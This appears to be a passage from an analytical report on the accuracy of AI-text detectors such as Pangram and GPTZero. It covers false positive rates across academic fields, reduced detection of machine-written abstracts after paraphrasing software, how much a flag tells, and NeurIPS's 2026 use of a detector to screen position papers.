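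Labels are also uncertain for recent texts. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025 that the researchers hadn't altered, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. The paper treats this as a sign that the detectors behave unevenly across fields. Greater use of AI by theologians seems a likelier explanation, because Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from the earlier period. That result is hard to reconcile with an FPR above about 4%, unless human writing in theology has changed substantially since.

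### Deliberate disguise

All of these tests become harder when someone tries to avoid detection. The same study ran its abstracts through commercial software that rewrites text for this purpose, and Pangram and GPTZero then flagged no more than 4% of the machine-written ones. The researchers didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some may have been unusable. PAN's altered characters and very short texts also caused trouble for many systems.

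A TPR measured on undisguised text doesn't apply to people who are trying to avoid detection. A retest on disguised text should use the same source texts and threshold, measure the TPR again, and check that the disguised texts keep their original meaning. The result will apply only to the kind of disguise tested.

### Low false positive rates that carried over

The best commercial detectors have had low FPRs on very different kinds of human text. Pangram flagged none of the 306 older abstracts, none of Epoch AI's 495 passages and one of the 5,000 PNAS abstracts. GPTZero also flagged none of the older abstracts or Epoch AI's passages. These texts include fiction and blogs as well as science, and outside researchers ran all three tests.

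An FPR this low makes a flag informative even when the detector misses most machine text. Pangram's lowest TPR was 20.2%, for Muse-Glimmer. One false flag in 5,000 gives an upper limit of 0.11% for the FPR, so a flag multiplies the odds of machine writing by at least 20.2/0.11, or about 180. If 5% of abstracts came from Muse-Glimmer and people wrote the rest, at least 90% of flags would be correct. The absence of a flag would be only weak evidence of human writing, since about 4% of unflagged abstracts would still come from Muse-Glimmer.

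Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram in 2026 to screen submissions to its position paper track and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review, which implies about 970 submissions. If the false positive rate on PNAS abstracts also applied to these submissions, we would expect at most about one false flag.

Nobody has shown that the detector's result on the PNAS abstracts also holds for the position papers. The position papers were recent, and their authors may write differently from those whose abstracts PNAS published a decade earlier. The older texts were also public, so a company could have trained its detector on some of them. A better check would use new, unpublished papers whose authors could show drafts to prove that they wrote them. It would also have to use the current version of the detector, since Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September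 2026.
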